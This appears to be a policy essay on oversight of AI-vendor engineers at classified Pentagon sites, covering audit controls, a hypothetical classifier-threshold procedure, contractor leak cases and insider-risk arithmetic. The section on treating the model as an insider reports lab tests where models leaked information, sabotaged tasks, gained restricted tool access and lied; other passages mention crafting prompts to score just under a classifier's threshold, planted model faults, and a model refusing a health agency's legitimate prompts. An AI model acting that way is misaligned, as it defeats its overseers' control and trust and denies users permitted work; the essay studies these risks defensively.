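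Session recording (control AU-14) captures what a person does during a session, such as the commands typed and the screens viewed, so that an investigator can replay it later. It doesn't block actions as they happen. On a classified AI system, the recording may contain secret prompts, so the agency has to restrict who may watch it.

Someone other than the engineer must hold the logs. Under control AU-9, an agency can send records to a separate machine and limit who may manage them, because an administrator who can edit the log can hide anything else they do. When OpenAI runs the safety stack, its staff should not be the only people who hold the record of changes to its classifiers. But if the government alone holds the record of prompts, the vendor cannot check whether anyone deleted evidence of a contract breach.

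NIST's default controls for systems of moderate or high importance include least privilege and separation of duties. Two-person approval and session recording are not defaults, but agencies can add them. The public does not know which controls the Pentagon applies to embedded AI engineers, so some offices may use all four and others only the defaults.

### Example: loosening a classifier

In this hypothetical example, a classifier scores each prompt from 0 to 1 for likely misuse, and the system blocks any prompt that scores 0.80 or more. An office that studies bomb attacks complains that the filter keeps blocking ordinary questions about explosives, and it asks for a higher threshold.

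The head of the office files a written request and attaches a few blocked prompts. The vendor's engineer reads them, agrees that they are legitimate and proposes a threshold of 0.90. The request lists the office, the current and proposed settings, and the reason for the change. It covers only this office, because another office may have no good reason to ask about explosives.

*Approval.* A government security officer and a government AI specialist both review the plan. They can approve a test but don't yet allow the change to go live. The engineer who wrote the proposal cannot approve it.

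*Test.* A tester who did not write the proposal runs a copy of the classifier on a separate system. The government keeps the test prompts so the engineer cannot tune the classifier to pass. The test set contains 1,000 legitimate prompts and 100 examples of misuse. The office sends about 10,000 prompts a day, of which perhaps 10 are misuse.

| Threshold | Legitimate test prompts blocked | Misuse test prompts caught | Legitimate prompts blocked per day | Misuse missed per 30 days |
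|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 40 of 1,000 | 95 of 100 | about 400 | 15 |
| 0.90 | 10 of 1,000 | 88 of 100 | about 100 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 4 of 1,000 | 70 of 100 | about 40 | 90 |

Moving to 0.90 spares the office about 300 interruptions a day, but lets through 21 more cases of misuse each month. Moving from 0.90 to 0.95 spares only another 60 interruptions a day and lets through a further 54 cases a month. The engineer can calculate these figures, but the government has to decide whether fewer interruptions justify missing more misuse. The reviewers should also remember that 100 examples of misuse is a small sample, and that real offenders may phrase their requests differently.

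*Release.* The two reviewers accept 0.90. An administrator, who is neither the engineer nor the tester, installs the new setting for the one office while the system records the session. The log goes to a separate server and shows the old and new values, the classifier version, the test results and the names of everyone involved. Wei and Shu recommend that the government hold a record of this kind, covering versions, prompts, the rules they trigger and human interventions.

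*Rollback.* For the first two weeks, a cleared government reviewer reads a sample of the prompts that score between 0.80 and 0.90, which the old setting would have blocked. If the sample contains more misuse than the test predicted, the administrator restores the saved 0.80 setting, which takes minutes. Restoring it doesn't undo whatever users did with the answers the model already gave to prompts that got through.

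Under this procedure, a dishonest engineer would need help to weaken the filter unnoticed. But changing one number takes several days of work by four or five cleared people, and an office in the middle of a war may well skip steps. The procedure also assumes that the government reviewers understand the test results. If they don't, they will tend to approve whatever the engineer recommends.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

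The Pentagon has already had trouble with supervisors who could not judge the work they oversaw. ProPublica's *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (Dudley, 2025) described how Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the department's cloud systems. The engineers worked through "digital escorts", US-based staff with security clearances, because they were not allowed to touch the systems directly.

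An engineer would file a ticket for a job such as updating a firewall or reading logs to find a fault. An escort took the ticket and met the engineer online. The engineer sent the commands, and the escort copied them into the government's cloud.

Many of the escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers. Some were former military personnel with little coding experience, and one job advertisement offered pay starting at $18 an hour. An escort told ProPublica that they trusted the engineers not to do anything malicious but "really can't tell". Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, said an escort would have no idea if a script with a harmless name did something harmful.

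Microsoft replied that its escorts were trained to protect data, that its global staff had no direct access to customer systems, and that it followed the government's requirements. The Defense Information Systems Agency at first struggled to find anyone who knew of the programme. It later said that the Defense Department used escorts in "select unclassified environments". ProPublica has since reported that a security plan Microsoft submitted to the Pentagon in 2025 mentioned escorted access but not that the engineers were in China.

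In July 2025, soon after the story appeared, Microsoft said it would stop using China-based teams for this work, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a review. In August Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern to Microsoft, an outside audit of the programme at the company's expense and a separate government investigation. In September the Pentagon tightened its rules for cloud suppliers, barring staff based in China and requiring a record of maintenance by other foreign engineers. That December, Congress used the defence policy law to ban access from China and other adversary countries.

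ProPublica did not identify an act of sabotage. The data was sensitive but unclassified, at Impact Levels 4 and 5, and an American engineer with a Top Secret clearance poses a different risk from an unvetted engineer in China. The case still shows a control failing while everyone appeared to follow it. An escort attended every session, and NIST's catalogue already called for technically qualified escorts.

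Most of the Pentagon's remedies concerned where the engineers were, but an escort who cannot read a script will struggle to check an engineer's work wherever the engineer is. Even a skilled escort has a harder job with AI than with ordinary maintenance. A change of threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 is easy to read, but a replacement classifier is a large file of numbers, and no one can tell by looking at it whether its maker has trained it to ignore certain requests. Watching the engineer is almost useless for that kind of change, so the agency has to depend on tests.

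### Can staff in the loop detect misuse?

OpenAI offers its cleared staff as extra assurance that the Pentagon will not misuse its models. That assurance depends on whether people who work closely with a military customer can see what the customer is doing. Microsoft's work for Israel's armed forces suggests that they may not be able to.

Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham reported in the Guardian in January 2025 that Israel's defence ministry had bought about 19,000 hours of engineering support and consultancy from Microsoft between October 2023 and June 2024, for around $10 million. Microsoft staff therefore worked closely with a range of military units for months during the war.

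In May 2025 Microsoft published the results of a review of this work. After interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents, with help from an outside firm, it said it had found no evidence that its cloud or AI products had been used to target or harm people in Gaza. But it said it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, and could not see the ministry's work on clouds run by other companies.

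Three months later, *'A million calls an hour'* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had been using Microsoft's cloud since 2022 to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Leaked files showed 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands by July 2025. Microsoft's engineers had worked with the unit to secure a separate area of the cloud, and one internal document described daily contact between them. Microsoft said it had not known that the unit was using its services to collect civilians' calls.

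Microsoft then ordered a second review. In September its president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the unit's storage and AI subscriptions. Smith said the reviewers had not opened the customer's content and had worked from the company's own business records, emails and messages. He also thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its customer privacy commitments.

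Microsoft's staff may not have heard the recordings, since an engineer can secure a storage system without listening to its contents. Some may have guessed the purpose and not told headquarters. The Guardian reported that executives worried that employees in Israel had not been fully open with the first review. Or the company may have known more than it admitted. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct, but in each case having vendor engineers there did not lead to a timely public warning or a decision to stop, and Microsoft acted because of information from journalists.

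OpenAI's arrangement could work better than Microsoft's. Microsoft sent engineers to build and support systems, while OpenAI has promised to provide safety researchers and classifiers that examine the requests themselves. Someone whose job includes looking for misuse is more likely to find it than someone hired to fix storage. But Microsoft was running a commercial cloud, could examine its billing records and could discuss the matter publicly. An engineer in a classified office might see a single suspicious prompt without the background to interpret it, and could not discuss it publicly or even with most of OpenAI's managers.

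To be a real safeguard, staff in the loop would need the right to read a sample of prompts that the customer did not choose, a cleared superior to report to, and the authority to pause a use or refer it to someone who can. Nothing that OpenAI or the government has made public shows that OpenAI's staff have any of these.

### What the vendor can no longer repair

If Anthropic cannot access a deployed model, then a bribed Anthropic employee cannot tamper with it, and neither can an intruder who has taken over an employee's account. But this also shuts out the people most likely to notice the model failing in a new way.

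The district court described a small example from 2025, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. The court did not give the content of the prompts, but a model trained to avoid helping with biological weapons might well refuse questions about dangerous germs. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. The record contained no evidence that the agency was unhappy with the fix.

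The same fault would take longer to fix on a sealed classified network. Anthropic would not see the refusals, so it would have to wait for someone to complain, and that person might have to leave out the prompts. If the fault came from the model's training, fixing it would mean waiting for a replacement model. Meanwhile, users would work around the fault or stop using the tool.

Users notice when a model refuses a request, but if it quietly omits one cable in a hundred, they have no reason to complain, and a developer without access cannot spot the pattern. The agency then has to find such errors itself by checking samples of the model's work against the original documents.

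Wei and Shu suggest ways for an agency to limit the damage without giving the vendor control. It can pin a version, which means keeping the same model until it chooses to change. It can save the previous version in case it needs to go back, and plan how the office will work if no model is available. But a pinned model keeps its old faults as well as its familiar behaviour. The previous version may also have different faults, so the agency needs someone who can tell which version is worse.

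An agency can avoid much of this trade-off by granting read access and write access separately. To notice and diagnose a fault, a vendor's engineer mainly needs to read the failed prompt, the answer, the version number and the relevant part of the log, whereas tampering requires the ability to change the system. The agency could let a cleared engineer read selected failures and propose a correction, and leave government staff to test and install it. The engineer could also write an unclassified imitation of the failed prompt, which a security officer could clear for release to the developers outside.

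An engineer with read-only access can leak the secret prompts they see, and some repairs require changes that only the vendor knows how to make. But an engineer could still use that access to examine failures and catch many faults that would go unnoticed if the vendor had no access to the model.

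## Insider risk and the record of contractor cases

Engineers with authorised access can cause harms other than leaks, and not all harm is deliberate. Official US definitions of insider risk include harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", as Pistillo, Stix and colleagues point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026).

### Four kinds of harm

A vendor engineer who sees analysts' prompts might expose classified information by copying the prompts, photographing them or describing them to someone. Prompts can be more revealing than the underlying documents, because they show what an agency wants to know and what it has failed to find out.

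*An insider can take the company's model or details of its safeguards.* *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) warns that a thief who copies a model's weights can train away its safety measures and use it without any of the developer's safeguards. Stealing less valuable material can also do harm, because someone who knows how a classifier scores prompts can write harmful requests that score just below the threshold. On a classified network, the thief could just as well be a government administrator, in which case the vendor's engineer may be best placed to notice.

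An engineer might tamper with the system by training a classifier to ignore certain requests, or by altering a model's instructions so that it leaves out a subject. Tampering can also include refusing to hand over control. Pistillo and colleagues cite Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco who denied other officials administrative control over parts of its network.

An honest person with powerful permissions can do damage by mistake. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. An embedded engineer might switch off logging during a repair and forget to restore it, or cause what security officers call a spill by pasting a classified prompt into an unclassified fault report.

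Different controls work against each of these risks. Bag searches at the exit may catch a stolen drive but won't stop a bad update. Two-person approval can catch both sabotage and mistakes, but it doesn't stop an engineer from disclosing what they remember.

### Duties to two organisations

A cleared engineer signs a lifelong agreement with the government not to disclose classified information, and usually a separate contract with the employer to protect its trade secrets. These duties don't conflict most of the time, because the government and the employer both want the product to work.

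An engineer's obligations to the developer and the agency conflict when one organisation needs to know what the other wants to keep secret. For example, an engineer might find that a model confuses ship names when it summarises intercepted messages in a particular dialect. The developer needs to know, since other customers may have the same problem, but the agency may want to hide the fault because describing it would reveal whose messages it intercepts. The engineer may also know of an unpublished way around the model's safeguards. The agency would want to hear about that at once, while the developer may be restricting the information until it has a fix.

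Knowledge can also leak without anyone handing over a document. If an engineer returns to headquarters and argues for more training data in a particular dialect, colleagues may guess why. The engineer may not realise how much the suggestion reveals. An agency can teach its embedded staff which subjects to avoid, but what they have learned can still influence their recommendations.

Warning signs are also harder to spot when they are split between two organisations. The agency might see an engineer opening unusual files late at night, while the employer knows the engineer has just been passed over for promotion and is looking for another job. Neither fact means much alone. US rules require cleared companies to run insider-threat programmes and report adverse information about their cleared employees, but a manager may not think a disappointing pay review is worth reporting. The employer can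 dismiss the engineer and the agency can remove the engineer's access, so each has to tell the other promptly when it acts.

### Three contractors who took secrets out of the NSA

Edward Snowden worked at the NSA's site in Hawaii, first as a systems administrator for Dell and then, for less than three months, for the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. The House intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that he had removed about 1.5 million classified documents. It also said he used his administrator's access to search colleagues' drives and obtained some of their credentials by misleading them. Snowden disputes the committee's account.

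Monitoring did not stop Edward Snowden, and officials told Reuters that the NSA had not installed its newest anti-leak software in Hawaii because the site's network lacked the capacity to run it. The public learned of the leak from newspapers in June 2013. The NSA then introduced a two-person rule for administrators and promised to cut their number by about 90%. Three years later, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access.

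Snowden says he wanted to expose unlawful surveillance, and a federal appeals court held in 2020 that the phone-records programme he revealed had broken the law. His motive matters for judging what he did, but much less for deciding what an engineer's account can access, because a foreign spy could have used the same permissions.

Harold Martin went undetected for far longer. He took classified material home for about 20 years while working for at least seven contractors, and no check at any of his workplaces exposed him. Pistillo and colleagues describe him as an IT specialist. When the FBI searched his house and car in August 2016, it found paper documents and, by the government's estimate, about 50 terabytes of data, not all of it classified.

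The NSA found Martin through a tip from Kaspersky, a Russian security company whose researchers had received cryptic messages from a Twitter account linked to him, according to Politico. Prosecutors did not charge him with giving the material to anyone. He pleaded guilty to retaining national defence information and in 2019 received a nine-year sentence. Booz Allen, his employer when the FBI arrested him, hired former FBI director Robert Mueller to review its security.

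Reality Winner was a translator for the contractor Pluribus International at an NSA site in Georgia. In May 2017, less than three months after she started, she printed a single document, a report on Russian hacking before the 2016 election, and mailed it to The Intercept. She admitted to the FBI that she had no need-to-know, but she was still able to find and print the report on the system.

A reporter showed the government a copy to check that it was genuine. The copy appeared creased, suggesting that someone had printed it and carried it out. The NSA's records showed that six people had printed the report, and only Winner's work computer showed email contact with the outlet. The FBI arrested her within days, and a judge later sentenced her to five years and three months. The NSA has not publicly explained what it changed afterwards.

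The print log worked well as evidence but did not prevent the leak. Recordings of an AI engineer's sessions would have the same limit, though knowing about them may deter some people.

### Stolen hacking tools and deleted databases

The case of Peter Williams is the closest parallel to an AI engineer stealing a model, because he took his own company's product. He ran Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he sold at least eight components of those tools to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer. The Justice Department put the company's loss at $35 million.

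According to court documents, Williams had "super-user" access to Trenchant's secure network and copied the tools onto a portable drive. When the company learned in 2024 that one of its products had leaked, it put him in charge of the investigation. It also fired another employee, who says Trenchant made him a scapegoat. Williams eventually confessed to the FBI and pleaded guilty in October 2025. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison, and the Treasury imposed sanctions on the broker.

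Trenchant's access controls kept outsiders away from the tools, but one trusted manager could copy the tools and also had authority over the inquiry. An AI developer could make the same mistake by having its senior engineer at a classified site both administer the model and investigate irregularities in its logs.

The Opexus case concerns deletion more than theft. Opexus hosts records for dozens of federal agencies, including files on freedom-of-information requests. It employed the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, who had both gone to prison after pleading guilty in 2015 to offences that included hacking. Opexus told reporters that its background checks had gone back seven years, not quite far enough to cover those convictions, and conceded that it should have done more.

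The company fired both brothers in a remote meeting in February 2025. In an indictment that November, prosecutors alleged that one brother's account still worked, that he used it within minutes to delete about 96 government databases, and that he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. These systems were not classified, but the same failure could occur on any network if an employer fires someone before all of their accounts are closed. The risk is greater with embedded staff because the vendor decides when to dismiss an engineer, while the agency controls the engineer's account.

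In four of the five cases, nobody raised the alarm until material had left the organisation, and at Opexus the alarm came after the deletions. These cases may make monitoring look worse than it is. An agency that stops a leak early has good reason not to publicise it, so the public record contains mostly failures.

The five contractor cases do not show that contractors are riskier than government employees. Pistillo and colleagues also list insiders who worked directly for the government, including Robert Hanssen at the FBI, Ana Montes at the Defense Intelligence Agency and Chelsea Manning in the Army. To compare the two groups, a researcher would need to know how many people in each had similar access and how many abused it. The five cases are better evidence about how permissions affect the amount taken. Snowden and Williams had administrators' powers and took a great deal, while Winner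 had an ordinary account and took one report. Martin is a partial exception because he collected an enormous amount mainly by doing so over a long time.

### Allegations and a conviction at AI companies

No public case involves an AI developer's engineer stealing secrets from a classified site, but in January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of the company's trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced charges that he took confidential AI files while secretly working for two technology companies in China. The files described the chips and software of Google's AI data centres, which shows that valuable AI secrets include much besides model weights.

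A more recent case remains an allegation. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, and prosecutors accused him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to the complaint, as summarised in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026), OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Alfozan had joined the company in July 2025 and had no authority to enter the room. Prosecutors say he had asked an office productivity tool where executives worked, and security staff later found a second recorder in his bag.

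Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to a single count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report. A judge agreed on 24 November to release him on a $1 million bond, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). His lawyer said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over.

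Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, reports that OpenAI told the Associated Press it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. The allegations concern a company office, not a classified network. But Kanchwala reports that people regularly discussed the company's research and its dealings with government in the room where the recorder was found. Classified material should never come up in such a room, but an outsider might still learn which agencies are buying, what they have complained about and which engineers the company is about to send them. Tucker reports that the room had no security camera when someone installed the recorder.

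### How likely is a malicious insider?

Malicious insiders are rare, so they are hard to find even with a good detector. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose an agency monitors 1,000 cleared staff, one of whom is malicious. Its system flags 90% of malicious people and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. On average, it will produce 0.9 correct alerts and about 10 false ones (1% of 999), so about 92% of the people it flags will be innocent.

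Catching every malicious insider instead of 90% of them would raise the share of flagged people who are malicious insiders only to about 9%. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 47%. An agency might do this by requiring two independent signs, such as unusual file access and an unexplained foreign contact, but it would then miss insiders who show only one. False alarms waste investigators' time, can end an innocent person's career, and lead everyone else to expect alerts to be wrong.

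If an agency takes in six vendor engineers, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being malicious, the chance that none is malicious is 0.999⁶, or about 99.4%. The chance that at least one is malicious is about 0.6%.

The agency's own staff are much more likely to include a malicious insider. With 600 analysts and the same individual odds, the chance of at least one is about 45%, and adding the six engineers raises it by only about 0.3 percentage points. These figures don't account for what each person can reach. The next table assumes that a malicious insider takes every file within reach.

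| Group | People | Files each can reach | Average number of files lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts with ordinary accounts | 600 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Engineers with administrator rights | 6 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |
| Engineers limited to selected failures | 6 | 1,000 | 6 |

Each average is the number of people times one in 1,000 times the number of files each person can reach. The six engineers with administrator rights account for ten times the expected loss of the 600 analysts. Removing three of the engineers would halve their expected loss to 3,000 files, while limiting all six to the failures they need to examine would cut it to 6. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report to regulators how many people hold each level of access, which is more informative than the size of the workforce.

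The same reasoning applies to tampering and honest error, where the damage depends on how many users a change affects. An engineer who can replace a classifier for the whole network can harm more users than one who can alter only a single office's settings.

The 0.6% figure is correct only if the engineers' loyalties are independent of one another, and they probably aren't. The six have the same employer and manager, and may share a grievance. If their company has a dispute with the government, as Anthropic did in 2026, all of them will hear about it on the same day. A foreign intelligence service that wants the model may approach several of them. The Akhters, who were brothers as well as colleagues, are an extreme example of such linked loyalties.

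If the engineers' loyalties are linked in this way and each still has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being malicious, the chance of at least one malicious insider falls slightly, because malicious engineers are more likely to appear together. For any two independent engineers, the chance that both are malicious is one in a million. If one being malicious gives the other a 10% chance of being malicious too, the chance rises a hundredfold, to one in 10,000. Two-person approval is therefore weak when both people work for the vendor.

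The odds of an insider attack also probably differ from person to person. An intelligence service will try harder to recruit someone who can copy the weights than someone who writes training slides. Reducing an engineer's privileges may therefore lower the chance of an attack as well as the damage it would do.

### Clearances and continuous vetting

Snowden, Martin and Winner all held Top Secret clearances, and investigators had found nothing in their pasts that they considered disqualifying. Snowden's case suggests that investigators could have been more thorough. According to the Wall Street Journal, a government review found that the private firm that rechecked him in 2011 had not properly verified his account of an earlier security violation. But even a perfect investigation would be of little help in predicting a decision that a person makes two years later.

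The government used to re-examine people with Top Secret clearances about every five years. It now runs continuous vetting, in which DCSA automatically and regularly checks criminal, financial and other records. This should reveal an arrest or a sudden debt much sooner. It is less likely to reveal a change of political belief, and it would not detect someone taking papers home unless something else about that person appeared in the records. To catch that, agencies rely on monitoring what people do on classified networks, as the National Insider Threat Task Force requires.

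An individual's Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average in early 2025, according to DCSA figures that exclude the slowest tenth of cases. A developer that wants to replace an engineer quickly will therefore send someone who already has a clearance, whether or not that person knows the model best. The delay also encourages an agency to keep the few cleared engineers it has and give them wider permissions.

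The September 2026 plan to speed up clearances for startups covers the company's clearance. Vincent reported that a startup would give the Defense Innovation Unit information about its products, and perhaps its plans for them, in return for a low-cost contract. If DCSA found the company suitable, the unit would hold the clearance on the company's behalf for more than a year. The company could then join classified discussions before winning a large contract.

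DCSA's chief operating officer, Blake Moore, said a faster process was already cutting the time for such companies by a factor of five or six. The agency now reviews facilities, people and infrastructure at the same time instead of one after another, and uses AI to sort cases. A cut of that size would shorten Anthropic's 18-month wait to three to four months, though Moore did not say how long the process took before the change.

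Running the same checks in parallel need not weaken them. Using AI to prioritize cases could weaken them if it gives the wrong cases low priority, and DCSA has not published error rates. The plan is reasonable for admitting a company's representatives to a briefing, but it would be a poor reason to give them administrator rights, because a faster clearance provides no new information about whether they can be trusted with those rights.

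Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that AI companies match the depth of vetting to the harm each person's access could cause. Most employees would need only basic checks. Those who query unreleased models or test them for weapons knowledge would face questions about their foreign contacts. The few who can move raw weights or disable safeguards would face the strictest review, followed by continuous vetting.

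Companies cannot do all of this vetting alone. California requires an employer that buys an investigative report on a candidate to let the candidate request a copy, so a candidate suspected of links to a foreign intelligence service could read about the suspicion. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to offer willing AI companies help that may include vetting staff. Under Just Security's version of this help, the government would keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. That would protect sources, but an employee refused access on such advice might have no way to correct a mistake.

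Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also said that vetting for access to sensitive AI needs work, but they did not rank it among their ten most important priorities, which included detailed permissions for AI agents and hardware that keeps weights from being copied. *AI Security Priorities* discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services. Even so, the ranking agrees with the contractor cases, in which better limits on access would usually have helped more than another background check.

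### The argument over Anthropic's foreign employees

In its lawsuit with Anthropic, the Pentagon argued that the company's foreign employees made it a greater risk. Emil Michael said in a March 2026 declaration that these employees included many Chinese citizens, and that Chinese law could require them to help China's intelligence services.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public-sector work, answered in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's personnel undergo the same government vetting as anyone else who needs access to classified information. He added that, to his knowledge, Anthropic was the only AI company whose cleared staff had built the models meant for classified use. AIChief's *Pentagon Anthropic nearly aligned court filing reveals* summarises his reply. His statement about vetting can only apply to employees who work on classified projects, because the government does not clear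 a company's whole workforce, and with rare exceptions it clears only US citizens.

Michael's argument is therefore a weak objection to embedded engineers, because a Chinese citizen would not ordinarily be cleared to do that work. It is a stronger objection to how the model was trained. If cleared staff adapted Claude Gov from a general model trained by a much larger team, someone without a clearance could have planted a fault before the cleared staff received it. Ramasamy's answer does not rule this out. The Pentagon's own tests are meant to catch such faults, whoever planted them.

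The same concern applies to Anthropic's competitors. Just Security cites a CSET estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad, and all the large American developers recruit from this group. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which ruled for Anthropic in August, similarly observed that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. Because every supplier shares this kind of risk, it is a reason to test all their models but offers little basis for choosing which one to exclude.

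Nationality is also a crude guide to individual risk. Snowden, Martin and Winner were Americans, and Williams came from Australia, a close ally. But foreign governments do pressure their citizens abroad, sometimes through relatives at home, and vetting should take account of that. One way to do so is found in US arms-export rules, which in certain cases let a company screen employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel or continuing business ties, without treating citizenship alone as disqualifying.

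In June 2026, a broad restriction on foreign access shut out some of the people who best understood two new AI models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to them. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended the models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. Until the department withdrew the requirement on 30 June, any foreign employee needed to diagnose a fault would have been unable to use the models.

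### Treating the model as an insider

Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety company Apollo Research and the advocacy group AI Policy Network, argue that agencies should also treat the model as an insider. A model on a classified network has authorised access to secrets and sometimes permission to act, and it may do things that neither its developer nor its users intended. But most insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so a programme that monitors every engineer may not cover the model.

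In laboratory tests, models have disclosed information without permission, sabotaged tasks, quietly gained access to restricted tools and lied about what they had done. The paper acknowledges that researchers design these tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the results do not prove that a model will act this way in an office. A model can also cause a spill by mistake, for example by including a secret passage in an answer to the wrong user.

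The paper recommends that agencies test each model under hostile conditions that resemble its intended use, monitor it continuously and block harmful actions. It also recommends adding further controls for cases that testing and monitoring miss, and deciding in advance which behaviour would lead agencies to revoke a model's access, as they do for people.

The proposal is sensible, but the claim that the two kinds of insider are "functionally indistinguishable" goes too far. An agency can run a model through thousands of trial situations before admitting it, which it cannot do with a recruit. It can also limit a model to a few documents at a time and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong. But every copy of a model has the same weights, so if one copy has a hidden fault, they all do. Using a second copy to approve the first one's work therefore provides little protection.

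Monitoring a model also produces false alarms. In an office that sends 10,000 prompts a day, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions would produce about 100 false alerts daily. Someone has to separate these from the real alerts, and the vendor's engineers are likely to be the most able to do so. If they also maintain the monitor, the agency depends on them to report faults in their own company's product.

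## Field service representatives and dependence on the vendor

Armed forces relied on suppliers' staff to look after complicated equipment long before AI companies began sending engineers. A field service representative is a manufacturer's technician who accompanies a military unit to maintain equipment and train its users. Some weapons have needed these technicians for years, so their history helps show how long reliance on a vendor affects the customer's own skills.

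### Who directs a contractor in a war zone

The U.S. Army's *Field Support Helps Improve Readiness and Mobility* describes several kinds of specialist who work among soldiers. Contract field service representatives specialize in a particular weapon system and handle faults that soldiers can't fix. Field software engineers are the most similar to an AI company's engineers. Logistics assistance representatives also give technical help, but they are government civilians, so the Army already employs its own people for similar work.

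The military buys a representative's time either with the equipment or under a separate support contract, which sets out the tasks. Federal procurement rules generally bar agencies from supervising a contractor's staff as employees. The company assigns the work, and only a contracting officer can change what the contract requires. A colonel who wants a radar technician to spend the week on radios therefore has to ask the contracting officer. An AI engineer who sits beside analysts and hears about a new problem every day could easily start doing work outside the contract without anyone noticing.

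Technicians who deploy abroad with US forces are usually "contractors authorized to accompany the force" under Defense Department Instruction 3020.41. The Pentagon records where they are and gives them a letter listing the support they may receive, such as meals and medical care. They must obey the regional commander's orders on safety and security, and they may carry a weapon only with permission and for self-defence. During a declared war or a contingency operation, a court-martial can try them.

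The law of armed conflict treats these contractors as civilians. If the enemy captures them, the Third Geneva Convention entitles them to prisoner-of-war status, provided the armed forces authorised them to be there. The enemy may target them individually only while they take a direct part in hostilities, but it may still attack the headquarters where they work.

An AI engineer could directly participate in hostilities without handling a weapon. 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross counts passing on targeting information for a particular attack as direct participation, but not general support such as making weapons. The US government doesn't accept all of the guidance, though it also considers how closely an act is tied to the fighting. An engineer who repairs a tool for summarising supply reports probably wouldn't count as a direct participant, but one who adjusts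 a model to rank targets better for that night's strike might.

OpenAI's contract allows its engineers to work at theatre components, and the rules for them would depend on the location. An engineer at a command's headquarters in Florida would be an ordinary contractor on a domestic base, while the overseas rules would probably apply at a headquarters in the Gulf. The Pentagon used "other transaction agreements" for the 2025 AI prototypes. Its usual contract clause on deployed contractors doesn't automatically apply to such agreements, so officials have to write equivalent terms into them.

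### How F-35 units came to need the manufacturer

The best-documented case of dependence is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds and largely maintains. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has studied its upkeep since 2014.

Dependence on the vendor begins with the purchase. To repair its own equipment, a military needs technical data such as drawings, part numbers, repair instructions and software code. CSIS's *Who Controls the Wrench* explains that the government and the manufacturer negotiate rights to this data in the contract. The government pays for the data at once, but the savings come years later. The manufacturer also has a reason to keep the data. According to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that campaigns for repair rights, operating and maintaining a weapon can account for 70% of a programme's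 cost, and contractors sometimes bid low to win that later work.

The Pentagon bought the F-35 without much of this data. The aircraft needs over 8 million lines of code, all written by Lockheed Martin and its subcontractors. GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* (2023) reported that the programme had never acquired the source code it needed to maintain the software itself. An official told the auditors that the armed services had people able to maintain it, because they already maintained software for other aircraft.

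Units without the data turn to the representative. Military mechanics needed part numbers to order F-35 replacement parts, but the numbers were in a Lockheed Martin database that the mechanics could not open. GAO surveyed the 15 US bases with F-35 squadrons, and all 14 that answered a question about part numbers relied on contractors for them to some extent. Seven had to ask the local representative about half the time or most of the time, and three always had to.

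Mechanics at one base said they would not need contractors on the flight line if they had the part numbers. Mechanics on a ship lacked the data to fix a problem with ejection seats, so their unit had to bring in a manufacturer's representative by helicopter. Written requests for missing data could take up to 60 days to answer. Some of the representatives' value therefore came from information the Pentagon could have bought rather than from rare skill.

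Military personnel lose skills when others do the work. Officials at one F-35 repair depot told GAO that the manuals were so vague that staff could not fix a part or learn how to. But programme officials said that depots that had what they needed repaired parts more than twice as fast as the original manufacturers.

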